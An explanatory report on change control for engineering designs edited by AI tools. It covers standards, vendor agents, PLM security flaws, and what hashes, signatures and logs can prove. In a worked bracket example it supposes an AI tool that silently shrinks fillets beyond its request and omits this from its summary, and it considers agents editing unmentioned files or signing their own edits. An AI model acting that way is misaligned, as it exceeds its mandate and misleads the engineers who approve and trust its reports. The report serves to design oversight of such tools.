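# Change control and provenance for engineering design changes made by AI

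## How a design change is reviewed and released

An engineering design change is any alteration to a design that a manufacturer has already released for use, whether to a model, drawing, parts list, material, software or specification. Such changes are routine because parts crack in service, suppliers stop making components and customers want lighter products. Manufacturers handle them through configuration management, which means knowing what the approved design is, controlling changes to it and checking that products match it. NASA warns in its handbook for systems engineers that doing this badly can put incorrect, ineffective or unsafe products into use.

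Engineers used to do all of this work themselves. AI tools now propose design changes, draft the paperwork and, in some products, make the edits. Whether the existing process would catch a harmful or unauthorised edit by such a tool depends on what each step checks.

### One change, from problem report to built product

Suppose a company builds an industrial machine in which a steel bracket, 4 mm thick, holds a pump to the frame. Service technicians find cracks in several brackets and file a problem report. An engineer looks at the cracks and wants to make the bracket 6 mm thick.

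She files a change request, which describes the change and the reason for it. She cannot edit the released model directly because it is the baseline, the approved version against which people judge later changes, and the shop floor, the buyers and the service manuals all depend on it.

The US Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Configuration Change Management (CCM)* (2024) describes the next steps and gives a target number of days for almost every one. A configuration manager, who looks after the baseline, and a senior engineer classify the request and reject it, put it on hold or let it go ahead. A go-ahead at this point authorizes only a formal proposal, which may take 30 days to write.

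In the impact assessment that follows, one specialist has seven days to look for effects on cybersecurity, and the chief engineer has seven days to assess airworthiness. A team from logistics, training, production, contracting, finance, testing and other departments then has 20 days to comment. For the bracket, production staff would check whether their press can bend 6 mm steel, and buyers would count the old brackets in stock. A stress engineer would rerun the finite element analysis, which computes stress and deformation by dividing the part into many small elements. The reviewers should also notice that the existing bolts are now too short.

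The proposal and the comments go to a change board, where the chair usually decides without a vote. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US defence handbook from 2001, includes a checklist for judging a contractor's process, and one item is whether the board is non-voting and lets members record their agreement or disagreement. In the Air Force process, the chair is normally the programme manager, who approves, disapproves or defers the proposal. The chair's signed directive serves as the change order, the record that describes, justifies and authorises the change. The target is 90 days from receipt of the formal proposal to the signature.

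Under the international guideline on the subject, ISO's *Quality management* (2017), the chair should have checked before signing that the change was necessary, that its consequences were acceptable, that it had been properly documented and categorised, and that the plan for carrying it out was satisfactory. These checks are sensible, but they do not explicitly include comparing the edited file with the old one, so a board can follow the guideline while working entirely from the description of the change.

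Minor changes go through a lighter review than major ones. NASA counts a change as major if it has a significant impact, for instance on safety, cost, the baseline specification or compatibility with neighbouring products, or if it requires reworking delivered units. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a government representative typically reviews a minor change only to agree that it is minor, and if the contract names no such representative, the contractor classifies the change itself. In the Air Force process, the configuration manager, the senior engineer and the programme manager classify the change. That seems safer, since a dangerous change mislabelled as minor might not reach the people best placed to stop it.

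Once the change order is signed, the company can release the new documents. *MIL-HDBK-61A* requires a contractor to withhold every document related to a major change until the government has approved the change. After release, the new drawing replaces the old one as the baseline.

The change also needs a starting point, which engineers call its effectivity. For the bracket it might be "machine serial number 1200 onwards". To choose that number, the company has to weigh how many old brackets it would scrap, how soon the new ones can arrive and how many versions of the machine it wants to support at once, though a safety defect may override all of these. The company must also decide whether to retrofit machines 1 to 1199. A retrofit costs more per machine because the company pays for the old bracket, the new bracket and the labour of swapping them.

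After a change is approved and released, someone still has to change the bracket on machine 1200. Kim Robertson, in *PLM or PDM or CM?*, complains that engineering software tends to treat release as the end of the process, when a change is not closed until every affected item has it. In the Air Force process, the configuration manager can close the record only after a named monitor signs evidence that the change is in place. Two kinds of audit provide further checks. A physical audit compares the built product with its documentation, so a bracket that matches a wrong drawing will pass. A functional audit verifies that the product achieves its specified performance.

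### New revision or new part number

The engineer must also decide whether to keep the bracket's part number and move the drawing from revision B to revision C, or to give the bracket a new part number.

Engineers use the form, fit and function test to decide whether a changed part needs a new part number or only a new revision. *MIL-HDBK-61A* defines form as the shape, size, mass and other physical parameters that characterise an item, fit as its ability to connect physically with other items or become part of them, and function as the action it is meant to perform. In practice, engineers check whether the old and new parts are interchangeable, because a literal reading of the test would require a new number for almost any change, even a slightly larger chamfer. Parts are interchangeable if they are equivalent in performance and can be exchanged without selecting a unit that happens to fit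 and without altering the part or its neighbours, apart from adjustment. The part number must change if the parts are not interchangeable; otherwise a new revision is enough.

The 6 mm bracket needs a new part number because it isn't interchangeable with the old one: a mechanic who fits it with the old bolts gets a weak joint. The complete pump mount, which includes the bracket and longer bolts, still fits the same frame and does the same job, so it can keep its part number and move up one revision. Each machine's serial number stays the same even when the company modifies the machine.

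Some parts are harder to classify. Robertson describes buying an ignition switch for a 1971 Ford van from a dealer decades after the van was made. It came with an adapter ring to make it fit, and he counts this as configuration management working well. But the handbook has a separate category, the replacement item, for parts that need drilling, filing or shimming during installation, and an adapter ring is similar to a shim.

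The decision matters because storekeepers and mechanics identify parts by their part numbers. If the engineer wrongly keeps the old number, two different brackets can end up in one bin under one label, and the paperwork won't show the mistake.

### The standards behind the process

The main written standard for this work is the American industry standard EIA-649, first issued in 1998. The current edition is revision C, SAE's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), which SAE recommends in place of the withdrawn revision B of 2011. It applies to anything from an aeroplane to a machine screw, and it organises the work into five functions. SAE's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, a companion document, lists them as follows:

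- Configuration planning and management. The company decides which items it will control, who sits on the board and who may approve what.
- Configuration identification. The bracket gets its number, its drawing gets a revision letter, and the approved set becomes the baseline.
- Configuration change management, which covers everything from the change request to the implemented change.
- Configuration status accounting. This is the bookkeeping: which revision is current, which proposals are open, which machines have the new bracket.
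- Configuration verification and audit, the comparison of products and records with the approved design.

ISO 10007 is the international counterpart, and its five activities are nearly the same. The third edition (2017) is still in force. ISO confirmed it in 2023 but has since marked it for revision, and a fourth edition is at the working draft stage. Aerospace buyers have their own, newer text, SAE's *EIA649-2A Configuration Management Acquisition Requirements for Aeronautics and Space* (2024).

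None of these documents is a law. ISO 10007 offers guidance, and EIA-649 binds a supplier when a customer writes it into a contract. The Department of Defense (2020) replaced *MIL-HDBK-61A* with revision B, which may not be cited as a requirement. Legal requirements come mainly from the regulators of particular products.

### What a PLM system and a digital thread hold

Most of this process, once handled on paper forms, now runs through product lifecycle management (PLM) software, which stores design data and routes changes for approval. The Air Force, for example, uses Siemens Teamcenter. The software keeps every revision of the models, drawings and parts lists, and marks which are released and which are still in progress. An engineer checks a file out to edit it and checks it back in afterwards. NASA advises buyers to look for version comparison, a log of who did what and when, automatic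 routing to approvers, and the ability to act as the only source of released information. Controlling the official copy achieves little if people can also get drawings from a shared folder or an old email.

The digital thread is the wider set of linked data that covers a product's requirements, models, analyses, manufacturing records and service records. For the bracket, it would link the vibration the pump mount has to survive, the model, the stress analysis, the inspection record of machine 1200 and the technicians' crack reports. Robertson wants the thread to preserve separate records of each delivered unit as designed, as built, as delivered and as maintained, because these come to differ over the decades. For example, he says that ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print computer chips, knows the exact configuration of well over 1,000 delivered systems, so its technicians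 can arrive with the right parts.

Trythall (2015), in *The Opportunity*, wrote that many aerospace companies relied on their PLM environment to sort out problems at release, and that this had proved inadequate. Robertson is harsher and blames developers who know little about configuration management. Both had something to promote, since Trythall was arguing for automated design tools and Robertson was writing for a vendor of competing software. Still, a PLM system can block the release of a drawing that lacks a signature, and it can list every assembly that uses the bracket if someone entered the links, but neither function does much to show whether 6 mm of steel is enough.

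### Four ways a change can go wrong

An unauthorised change is one that nobody with the authority to approve it has approved. For example, a technician with write access to the released files might thicken the bracket and tell no one, and the shop would start cutting 6 mm steel without a change order. To catch this, someone has to check each difference between the current design and the baseline for a valid approval. An auditor can do this without any engineering knowledge of the bracket. Access controls prevent many such changes, and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center lists them alongside audits and fixed windows for making changes.

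An undeclared edit is harder to spot, because it is part of a change that has a real approval. Suppose the change order describes a thicker bracket, and the board signs it, but the new model also has a bolt hole 1 mm wider than before, which the description does not mention. Nobody approved the wider hole, but a search for missing signatures will not reveal it. A reviewer can catch it by comparing the whole new file with the whole old file and matching every difference to a line in the description. Under a similar rule in the Air Force process for contract changes, engineering and configuration staff should read each contract proposal to make sure that it contains no change to the technical baseline.

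A harmful change can also be approved with its paperwork in order. Suppose an engineer proposes making pump brackets from aluminium instead of steel to save weight and describes the change completely, and the board approves it. A year later the brackets fail from fatigue and pumps fall off. The signatures are valid and the file matches its description, so only engineering work could have prevented the failure, such as a stress analysis with the right loads, a fatigue test, or a review by someone who knows how aluminium behaves under vibration.

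A missed follow-on change is one that another change made necessary but nobody carried out. For example, the bracket goes from 4 mm to 6 mm as approved, but the parts list still calls for the old bolts, which catch too few threads and work loose. *MIL-HDBK-61A* gives an example from electronics. A contractor redesigns a circuit card, which is normally the contractor's own decision, but the new card needs different test equipment or support software, for which the government is responsible. The redesign then counts as a major change, and the handbook warns that classing it as minor can cause significant problems in use. In both cases the fault lies in something the change left alone, so even a perfect comparison of the old and new models of the part would not reveal it. The check has to start from the changed part and follow its connections to everything that touches, uses or tests it.

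A company can do one of these checks well and the others badly. Strict access controls do nothing about the aluminium. A good stress analysis will miss the wider hole if the analyst worked from the description instead of the new file. Whether the process would catch a bad edit therefore depends on the kind of edit.

### Three roles for an AI tool

AI tools can enter this process in three roles, and the role decides which of the four failures the tool can cause.

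An AI tool's most limited role is to advise. The engineer asks which parts a thicker bracket would affect, and the tool answers from the PLM data. She still writes the request and edits the CAD model. A wrong answer can lead her to miss a follow-on change, or lead everyone to approve a harmful one, but the tool cannot alter the design itself.

In the second role, the tool drafts the change package, which includes the request, the impact assessment and perhaps the revised model. People still approve the package before anything becomes official. Undeclared edits are a more serious concern here because the same tool may produce both the edit and its description. An engineer usually remembers changing a hole herself, but if the tool changed it, she will know only if the tool's summary mentions the change or she inspects the model.

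In the third role, an AI agent applies the edit. An agent is an AI model that calls software tools and carries out several steps by itself. When the engineer tells it to update the pump mount for 6 mm plate, it opens and changes the design model, the drawing and the parts list. It may well include the bolts in the update, which is an advantage. It may also change a file that nobody mentioned, and if its account can write to released data, the result is an unauthorised change.

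An old NASA rule required each software project to designate, for every level of control, who may authorise changes and who may make them. A company can likewise let an agent make changes without letting it authorise them.

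## AI tools now used in design and change systems

By late 2026, manufacturers can buy AI tools that advise on a design change, tools that draft one, and at least one tool that applies it. Nearly every vendor advertises such a tool. Aras (2026), which sells PLM software, wrote early in the year that all providers of PLM and engineering software say they have integrated AI, but that most offer much the same chat assistant. Aras was promoting its own alternative at the time. Vendors' announcements also show little about how many engineers use these tools. Their documentation is more useful because it often describes what a tool can change and who must approve the change first.

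### Tools that advise

Oracle's Change Order Auditor checks a change order against a company's own rules, which the company writes in a table and uploads as a PDF. According to Oracle's *AI Agent* documentation for the auditor, an engineer starts the check by clicking a button in an open change order. The tool reads the order's main details, custom fields and list of affected items, applies the rules and emails the engineer a report of violations with suggested corrections. Oracle does not describe the tool making any edits, and an engineer needs only permission to view change orders to run it.

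The auditor checks paperwork. Oracle's list of its inputs doesn't include the CAD model, so the tool might flag a bracket change that lacks a safety category, but not a bolt hole that is 1 mm too wide. By default, the report goes to whoever started the audit, who may well be the person who made the mistake, though a company can add other recipients. Oracle does not state that a failed audit stops the order.

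AI tools can also affect who reviews a change by recommending a workflow template, which helps determine the reviewers. In *Introducing Teamcenter 2606*, Siemens announced that the June 2026 release of its PLM system uses AI to recommend workflow templates and task assignments based on past usage. If most earlier bracket changes went through a short review, the tool may repeat the old problem of treating a major change as minor by recommending a short review for one that needs a long one.

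Shilovitsky (2026), in *Engineering Change*, argues that agents should only advise. He writes for OpenBOM, a vendor of parts-list software, and proposes several narrow agents that would monitor a draft change while people work on it. One would check part numbers, another would check quantities, and another would compare the draft with the released parts list. They would work on a copy, so the released data would not change. The comparison with the released list is promising because it could expose an undeclared edit to the parts list before anyone signs. But Shilovitsky describes the agents as research and development.

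CAD programs have gained AI functions too. *AI Copilots Are Rewiring Mechanical Design* dates three launches to the autumn of 2025: Autodesk's Neural CAD, which generates shapes from text; the AI Advisor in PTC's browser-based program Onshape; and AURA, an AI companion for SOLIDWORKS. Some functions are modest, such as an AI selection helper in SOLIDWORKS. Machine Design's *AI Enhancements to CAD and CAE* describes how Proteus Motion, a maker of strength-training machines, uses it to smooth edges faster.

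The journalist Ralph Grabowski tried several CAD tools for *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, a 2026 article in Machine Design. He opened a demonstration assembly in Onshape, selected a part and asked the AI Advisor how thick it should be, which is roughly the question our bracket engineer faces. The wordy answer recommended Onshape's thickness analysis tool and linked to a general video about new features. When he asked where to find the tool, he got more text and a link to the help file. He had expected the Advisor to launch the command, or at least highlight its icon. An assistant that can't open a command is less helpful, but it is also unlikely to damage a released model.

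### Tools that draft the change

Oracle's Component Replacement Assistant does far more than Oracle's auditor. Suppose a supplier announces that it will stop making a bolt. An engineer attaches the supplier's notice to a change request and starts the assistant. According to Oracle's *AI Agent* documentation, the assistant finds the bolt in the company's data, lists the assemblies that contain it, suggests replacements, and looks up stock, purchase orders and work orders. It then creates a change order, marks the substitution in each parts list, assigns the approvers and sends them the order to sign.

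A person therefore approves the edit before it takes effect. However, Oracle tells customers to set up the change order to take effect on approval, so no later step remains for catching an error before the new parts list applies.

Oracle is commendably open about the assistant's limits, and several of them matter for safety:

- The search for affected assemblies returns at most 25 records and leaves out assemblies that will start using the part at a future date. If 40 assemblies use the bolt, someone has to notice that the list is incomplete, or the result is a missed follow-on change.
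- The tool can replace the part in at most seven assemblies at a time.
- It suggests replacements by comparing written descriptions within the same class of item. Two bolts can have nearly identical descriptions and different strengths, so a reviewer who trusts the suggestion might approve a harmful change.
- Each stage of the order can have only one reviewer or approver.

The most worrying limit is that the assistant could choose the wrong approvers. It relies on a company PDF that lists who must review what, and Oracle warns that "the agent hallucinates" if the tables in this file are not in Markdown, a simple text format. A formatting mistake could therefore send a change order to someone with no authority over it, and if that person signed, the unauthorised change would look approved.

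SAP's Change Record Management Agent seems to do less. SAP's *Joule Agents* catalogue describes an agent that reads the paperwork for an engineering change, from the problem report to the change notice, suggests next steps and can start the process itself. In SAP's software, a change record is essentially a folder that gathers the affected items and takes them through a process. A separate object, the change master, changes the items themselves, according to SAP's *Working with a Change Record*. An agent that only opened and filled change records would not alter the parts list, but SAP's description is too short to show whether this one can do more.

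SAP's *Getting to Know Joule Agents* says that the agents ask users to review and approve significant actions. Its example is a discount for a dissatisfied customer, so it is hard to tell whether a design change such as thickening a bracket would count as significant.

Aras has announced agents that mostly convert outside information into product data. Its BOM (bill of materials, or parts list) Assistant takes a supplier's spreadsheet or PDF and infers from the indentation and level numbers which part belongs to which assembly. Another agent turns requirements in Word, Excel or PDF files into structured records, and a third derives a product's options and rules from large numbers of parts lists. Aras' *Delivering scalable agentic intelligence to your digital thread* describes an agent that suggests new links, which human users approve before they enter the digital thread. Either a user or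 a preset condition can start these agents.

The agent could make an error as small as misreading one indent, which would put the long bolts for the pump mount in the parts list of the assembly next to it. An approver who sees several hundred correct lines may not notice.

The analyst firm Tech-Clarity reported that Aras planned to deliver the AI services behind these agents in the third quarter of 2026. The firm also described a builder that lets business users create and deploy their own agents without writing code. A manufacturer that allows this could soon be running agents that no vendor has documented.

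Text-to-part generators create part shapes from written requests. Grabowski asked one of them, AdamCAD, for a lock washer, a simple-looking part that he had found AI systems often get wrong. In AdamCAD, an AI model writes a script, and a separate CAD engine draws the part from it. Grabowski tried the four models available. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct washer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 were faster but got it wrong, and he gave up on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 after an hour. One washer is not enough to rank the models, and because it was a new part, the trial does not show how well any of them would edit a released one. It does show that the same tool can produce a correct or incorrect part depending on which model the user selects, which is a good reason to record which model made an edit.

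He could not test two other products, LeoAI and Bananaz. LeoAI's maker required payment of $99 for the first month, and neither company answered his requests for a trial.

### An aircraft developer's own agents

Beyond Aero, a French company with 80 engineers, is developing a six-seat business aircraft with hydrogen fuel cells, which it hopes to bring into service in the early 2030s. It has built an agent system, AeroAI, for its own use. Corporate Jet Investor's *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026) describes the system based on what the company and its managers told the magazine. AeroAI's agents run around the clock, trace the effects of changes and draft analyses for engineers to review.

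One group of agents, called Sentinel, checks every change to the 3D model, a requirement or a test result. It compares the change with the company's indexed engineering documents and with the rules the aircraft must meet for certification by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It is meant to produce a map of what the change affects and a list of proposed actions. Of all the tools here, Sentinel is aimed most directly at missed follow-on changes.

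Valentin Chomel, a co-founder, said that a named engineer reviews, approves and signs every output, and that the AI is "never validating or releasing anything by itself". A deterministic part of the system, which gives the same output for the same input, handles flight-test data, the matching of information to certification requirements and the release of documents. The part that explores designs can make mistakes. Chomel said, for example, that a wrong reference point could change a plus Z to a minus Z in a complex schematic, so that something points the opposite way. He relies on qualified engineers to catch this, so the system's safety depends on how often they catch such errors.

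### Tools that apply the change

Siemens' BOM agent, released with Teamcenter 2606, goes further than the others. An engineer can ask it in ordinary language to create a change notice, replace a part and show the affected assemblies. Siemens' *From engineering change to BOM execution* describes how the agent finds the assemblies, helps evaluate alternatives and then replaces the part everywhere it occurs. The consultancy CIMdata, reporting on a Siemens conference in 2026, says the agent can also edit parts lists and write change requests. Siemens' *What's New in Teamcenter 2506?* had already mentioned an AI function that could execute certain basic parts-list actions.

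Siemens states that a person confirms updates to the parts list before the agent applies them, and that the agent works within the customer's existing access controls and change processes. The engineer who confirms an update is probably the one who requested it and may have no authority to approve it, so confirmation is not equivalent to approval by a change board. Siemens demonstrates a replacement made under a change notice but does not say whether the agent would refuse to edit a released parts list without one. That presumably depends on how each customer has set up Teamcenter.

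The agent could well reduce missed follow-on changes, because it can update every assembly that uses a part, while an engineer might forget a few. But a user who carelessly confirms the wrong part could put it into all of those assemblies. Teamcenter 2606 also lets users revert parts-list changes in bulk, which helps if they notice the error before the factory has built anything.

Siemens says in *End-to-end automation & agentic workflows* that most successful deployments are semi-autonomous, meaning the agent proposes actions and automatically executes the steps that people have approved. Aras has a more ambitious plan, a three-step roadmap that ends in "trusted autonomy" across the product lifecycle, according to CIMdata's *The Agentification of PLM* (2026), a report on Aras's April conference. At the conference, Aras also demonstrated assistants that suggest design changes inside the engineer's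 CAD program.

Engineers can also build their own editing tools. Onshape describes a chatbot, built by a developer named Tilton, that turned a request for a Newton's cradle with five balls into Python code. The code ran on Tilton's computer and created simple shapes in Onshape through its programming interface. A homemade tool like this has no confirmation step unless its author adds one.

### Accounts and logs

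SAP is the clearest about whose account an agent uses. In a June 2026 compliance brief, SAP (2026) states that every Joule agent has its own identity and that an agent acting for a user gets at most a subset of that user's permissions. The log records permitted and blocked actions, the agent's permissions at the time, and the user who delegated the task. Users can override or reverse what an agent has done. The brief covers all of SAP's agents, including those for finance and personnel, and does not specifically discuss the change record agent.

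The other makers are less specific:

| Product | What it can alter | When a person approves | Account it uses | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens BOM agent | Parts lists | Before updates | Not stated; existing access controls apply | "Full traceability", without details |
| Oracle Component Replacement Assistant | Change orders and draft edits to parts lists | Before the edits take effect | Not stated; the user needs the right to create change orders | Changes and justifications, without details |
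| Oracle Change Order Auditor | No edits described | No edits to approve | Not stated; the user needs the right to view change orders | Not stated; the user gets a report by email |
| SAP Change Record Management Agent | Starts the change process; further edits not stated | For significant actions | Its own, within the user's permissions | Permitted and blocked actions, permissions, delegating user |
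| Aras task agents | Proposed links and structures | Before these enter the digital thread | Not stated | Not stated |

Siemens says that Teamcenter Copilot, the chat assistant that includes the BOM agent, enforces the user's existing permissions when it retrieves documents. The company also says that its AI Fabric, a layer that connects AI to engineering data, governs how customers log prompts and outputs. Siemens does not specify in either statement whose name appears in the history when the BOM agent replaces a part. If the engineer's name appears, the record may attribute to her an edit she barely looked at.

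Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is sensible but a weak safeguard in engineering, where a senior designer may be able to edit thousands of parts. ASUG, a user group for SAP customers, makes a similar point about purchasing. An experienced manager might pause at an odd unit price, while an agent with authority over purchase orders acts on whatever price it finds. Access control won't stop the order because the agent is authorized to place it.

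### Claims about speed

Most figures that vendors publish are about time saved. On its *Joule Agents* video page, SAP promises that the change record agent will reduce the time spent creating change requests by up to 20 percent. Siemens cites reports of work done "up to 80% faster" in specific activities. Both figures are best cases, and neither company says how many people it timed, on what tasks or against what comparison.

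CIMdata reports that Aisin, a car-parts supplier, cut development lead time by 30 percent. Aisin used AI agents, but it also had teams start working in parallel and looking for problems earlier, so the AI's share of the improvement is unknown.

Beyond Aero claims that AeroAI reduces the engineer-hours needed per page of certification documents by more than 200 percent. This is impossible, because a 100 percent reduction would mean no hours. The company may have meant that engineers now produce three times as many pages per hour. Sentinel's 24-hour time for assessing a change is a design target, and the 17-day industry average that Chomel compares it with is his own figure.

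None of these numbers comes from a survey of engineers with a stated sample and method, and none measures mistakes. A tool that halved the time needed to write a change order but doubled the number of wrong bolts would still score well. Grabowski's trial did check whether the part was right, but it covered only one washer.

### Incidents and security flaws

The makers' documents describe no case in which an AI agent altered product data without approval, and Grabowski found none in his trials. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Makers have little reason to advertise such cases, and a manufacturer that finds a wrong part in its data will usually fix it without telling anyone outside. The agents are also new. Siemens released its first in June 2026, and a bad edit made that month might not cause a crack for years. Even then, investigators might blame the engineer whose name is on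 the change order.

In March 2026, PTC disclosed a critical flaw in Windchill, its PLM system, that could let an attacker run programs on the server. PTC's *Article* CS466318 rates its severity at 10.0, the maximum, and reports no confirmed attacks on customers at that point. SecurityWeek's *CISA Flags Critical PTC Vulnerability That Had German Police Mobilized* reported that police in Germany went to companies in person to warn them. PTC had not yet released a patch.

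A second flaw followed in June, and this time attackers used it. SecurityWeek's *First-Ever Exploitation of PTC Windchill Vulnerability Discovered in the Wild* describes this as the first confirmed real-world attack on Windchill and notes that an attacker needs no login. Both flaws arose because the server rebuilt program objects from untrusted incoming data, which allowed a specially written message to run code. According to The Hacker News (2026), PTC had released patches about a week before the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. PTC's *Customer & Partner Updates* told customers to act immediately and said the company was fixing the servers it hosts.

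The security firm Field Effect (2026) reported that attackers were installing web shells, small programs that let them return to a server later. It warned of stolen designs, disrupted operations and attacks on other company systems. Attackers might also alter designs. In *CVE-2026-12569* (2026), Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, rates the flaw's potential impact on integrity as high, meaning that an attacker could change data as well as read it.

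None of these reports describes an attacker changing a drawing or a parts list, but someone who can run programs on a PLM server may be able to change a bracket's thickness without opening a change request. The permissions and confirmation steps that restrain an AI agent would not stop that person, because they apply only to actions taken through the software's normal functions.

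## What records, signatures and model comparisons can prove

A manufacturer that suspects a bad edit, by an intruder or by an AI tool, can examine the design file's records or the design itself. Hashes, signatures and logs help establish whether a file has changed and who handled it. Comparing the old and new models shows what changed. These methods catch different failures, so it helps to try them all on one part.

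### A bracket with an undeclared edit

The part is an aluminium bracket, 110 mm long and 10 mm thick. It is 30 mm wide for the first 60 mm and 20 mm wide for the rest. A fillet with a 3 mm radius rounds the inner corner on each side where the width steps down. An engineer asks an AI tool to move a 9 mm bolt hole in the wide end by 2 mm towards the step. The tool moves the hole but also reduces the radius of both fillets to 1 mm. Its summary mentions only the hole, so the smaller fillets are an undeclared edit.

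Sharp inner corners concentrate stress. The stress concentration factor, K, is the peak stress at the corner divided by the average stress in the narrow section. *Peterson's Stress Concentration Factors*, a standard engineering reference, gives a formula for a flat bar pulled along its length:

K = C₁ + C₂x + C₃x² + C₄x³

Here x is the reduction in width divided by the larger width, which is 10/30 or one third. The four coefficients depend on the depth of the step on each side, 5 mm, divided by the fillet radius. For the two radii, the formula gives:

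- 3 mm: K = 2.234 − 0.344/3 − 1.482/9 + 0.588/27 ≈ 2.0
- 1 mm: K = 3.036 − 0.469/3 − 0.708/9 − 0.866/27 ≈ 2.8

The peak stress at the fillets therefore rises by about 40 percent. Fatigue life, the number of load cycles before the part cracks, falls much faster. If life varies as stress to the power of minus 8, it drops about fifteenfold, because 1.4⁸ is about 15. If cracks start at the fillets, a bracket that should last 15 years could fail after one. The real drop may be much smaller, since metal is usually less sensitive to very small notches than this formula implies, but even a threefold drop could be dangerous.

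The smaller fillets also contain less metal. A fillet of radius r fills an area of (1 − π/4)r² in the corner, so the two fillets together lose about 34 mm³ of aluminium. That is 0.1 g from a 74 g bracket, too little to feel by hand.

### Hashes

A hash function turns a file into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, specified in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US government standard, produces a 256-bit digest, usually displayed as 64 characters. Changing even one digit in the file will almost certainly produce a different digest. According to NIST, it is computationally infeasible to find two different files with the same digest, so nobody should be able to create design files for a safe bracket and a dangerous one whose digests match.

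To use a hash, a company computes the digest of the approved file and stores it somewhere safe. Later, anyone can compute the digest of the file on the server and compare the two. If they match, the file has not changed since the company computed the first digest. If an intruder thickened a released bracket on a hacked PLM server, the digests would differ, unless the intruder could replace the stored one too. Accidental damage would also make them differ. Different CAD programs exchange models in a neutral format called STEP, and ISO (2015) warns that email software sometimes deletes or doubles a full stop at the start of a line in a STEP file.

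Comparing digests doesn't show whether the AI tool changed more than the bolt hole, because moving the hole alone would also change the digest. If the company takes its reference digest after the tool has finished, every later check will compare the model with a version that already has the 1 mm fillets, so it won't flag them.

A digest can also change when the design hasn't. A STEP file has a date and time in its header, so exporting the same bracket twice normally produces two different digests. Comparing digests is a good way to check whether a particular file has changed, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was to the design or only to the timestamp.

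### Signatures

A digital signature links a file to a key, and through the key to a person. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a private key, kept secret, and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign the bracket model, the engineer's software computes the file's digest and uses her private key to turn it into a signature. The factory computes the digest again and uses her public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, someone with her private key signed exactly this file, and she can't easily deny signing it later.

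The factory also needs to know that the public key is hers. It can rely on a certificate, usually in the X.509 format, in which an authority confirms that the key belongs to her. The certificate doesn't establish which changes she may approve. X.509 has a second part for permissions, but *Recommendations on Ensuring Traceability and Trustworthiness of Manufacturing-Related Data* (Hedberg, Helu and colleagues, 2020) reports that very little commercial software uses it. A junior designer's signature can be valid on a change that only the change board may approve, so a company still has to check each signature against its list of approvers.

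Suppose the engineer reads "bolt hole moved by 2 mm" in the tool's summary, finds it reasonable and signs the new model. Her signature is valid and covers the whole model, including the fillets. But it doesn't show that she opened the model, that she saw every difference or that the bracket will hold. It may even mislead colleagues into assuming that she checked the whole part.

NIST warns that the security of a signature system depends on keeping the private keys secret. This matters more when an AI agent works on the engineer's computer, because an agent that can call the signing software may be able to sign its own edit, and the result would look the same as the engineer's signature. A company can make this much harder by keeping the key on a physical token that requires a touch for each signature. Medical device regulators have their own rules on electronic signatures, but no signature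 rule can make a signer check the design change.

### Signatures inside product models

A company can store signatures in the design file itself. The third edition of the STEP file structure (ISO, 2016), which ISO confirmed as current in 2022, added signature sections at the end of the file. Each signature covers everything above it, including any earlier signatures. An approver can therefore sign after a checker without invalidating the checker's signature, but if someone then alters the model, both signatures fail.

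However, signatures are optional, and ISO notes that software written for earlier editions can read a signed file by ignoring them. An old program on the shop floor could therefore open an altered bracket model without warning. Someone could also delete the signatures, which would leave an ordinary STEP file. The factory needs a rule against accepting unsigned models, and software that enforces it.

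Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, have spent years extending signatures to the rest of a product's data. In *Embedding X.509 Digital Certificates in Three-Dimensional Models*, Hedberg, Krima and Camelio proposed putting certificates into 3D models, with an aerospace example. They noted that engineering had made little use of X.509, although websites and software makers had long relied on it. Their *Method for enabling a root of trust* (2019) then applied a structure of signatures to configuration management workflows common in regulated industries. A toolkit by Krima and Hedberg signs and checks STEP models, 3D PDFs, inspection files and G-code, the instructions that run machine tools.

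By 2020, Hedberg and colleagues had concluded that simply signing the data was "neither sufficient nor feasible", because supply chains are complex and use too many formats. They recommend that each signature in a file include at least five pieces of information:

- the source data that the signer reviewed
- the data that the signer actually signed
- the authorised use, such as production
- the reason for signing, such as verification, release or revision
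- the date

A checker should add the result of the check and a link to the report. Signers should also be able to choose which earlier signatures they vouch for. The STEP format makes each signer vouch for all of them, which causes legal problems when the signers work for different companies.

In one example, a checker signs the check of a naval ship's frame on 14 June 2019 with the result "pass with warnings". Six days later, an approver signs the release and attests to the check. A third signature, in July, marks a revision and attests to the release, but the file contains no separate check of the revision. A factory would have to look elsewhere to learn whether anyone had compared the revised frame with the old one.

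The five required items don't include a list of differences, which would help most in the bracket case. A company could require the engineer to sign a computer-generated comparison along with the model, so that the two fillets would at least appear in a document she had signed. She could still sign without reading it, but she couldn't claim that she hadn't been told about the fillets.

The files that reach the machine also tend to be unsigned. Hedberg and colleagues found no standard way to embed signatures in G-code or in STL, a common format for 3D printing. Many CAD programs save models in proprietary formats, which make signatures hard to audit. The engineer might sign a STEP copy of the bracket while the factory machines the part using an unsigned program based on a different revision.

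### Logs and ledgers

An audit log records who opened, saved and approved a file, and when. The order of these events can show that a file changed before anyone approved the change, so the log is the natural place to look for unauthorised changes.

How much a log helps with the bracket depends on its level of detail. A PLM system's log might record only that the engineer's account saved a new revision at 14:05, even if the AI tool did the work. A log of every command in the CAD program would include two commands that set a fillet radius to 1 mm. Anyone who read it would see the undeclared edit, but engineers rarely read command logs unless something has already gone wrong.

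A log also depends on the software that writes it. An intruder who controls the server may be able to alter a file without creating an entry, or delete the entry afterwards. One defence is to put a digest of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A blockchain works this way and gives copies to several organisations, so one dishonest administrator can't rebuild the chain unnoticed.

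Hedberg and colleagues recommend using a distributed ledger alongside signatures. In their scheme, the design's owner first registers a fingerprint of the signature to claim the design, then registers each transfer to a supplier. The ledger does not store the design itself. If the ledger contains any transaction from before the ownership claim, users should treat the design as compromised.

This would help a supplier confirm that it has the bracket the manufacturer released. It would also help the manufacturer trace a leaked file, which is the main case the researchers discuss. But a ledger preserves bad entries as well as good ones. If the manufacturer registers the bracket with 1 mm fillets, the ledger will show for decades that this was the official design.

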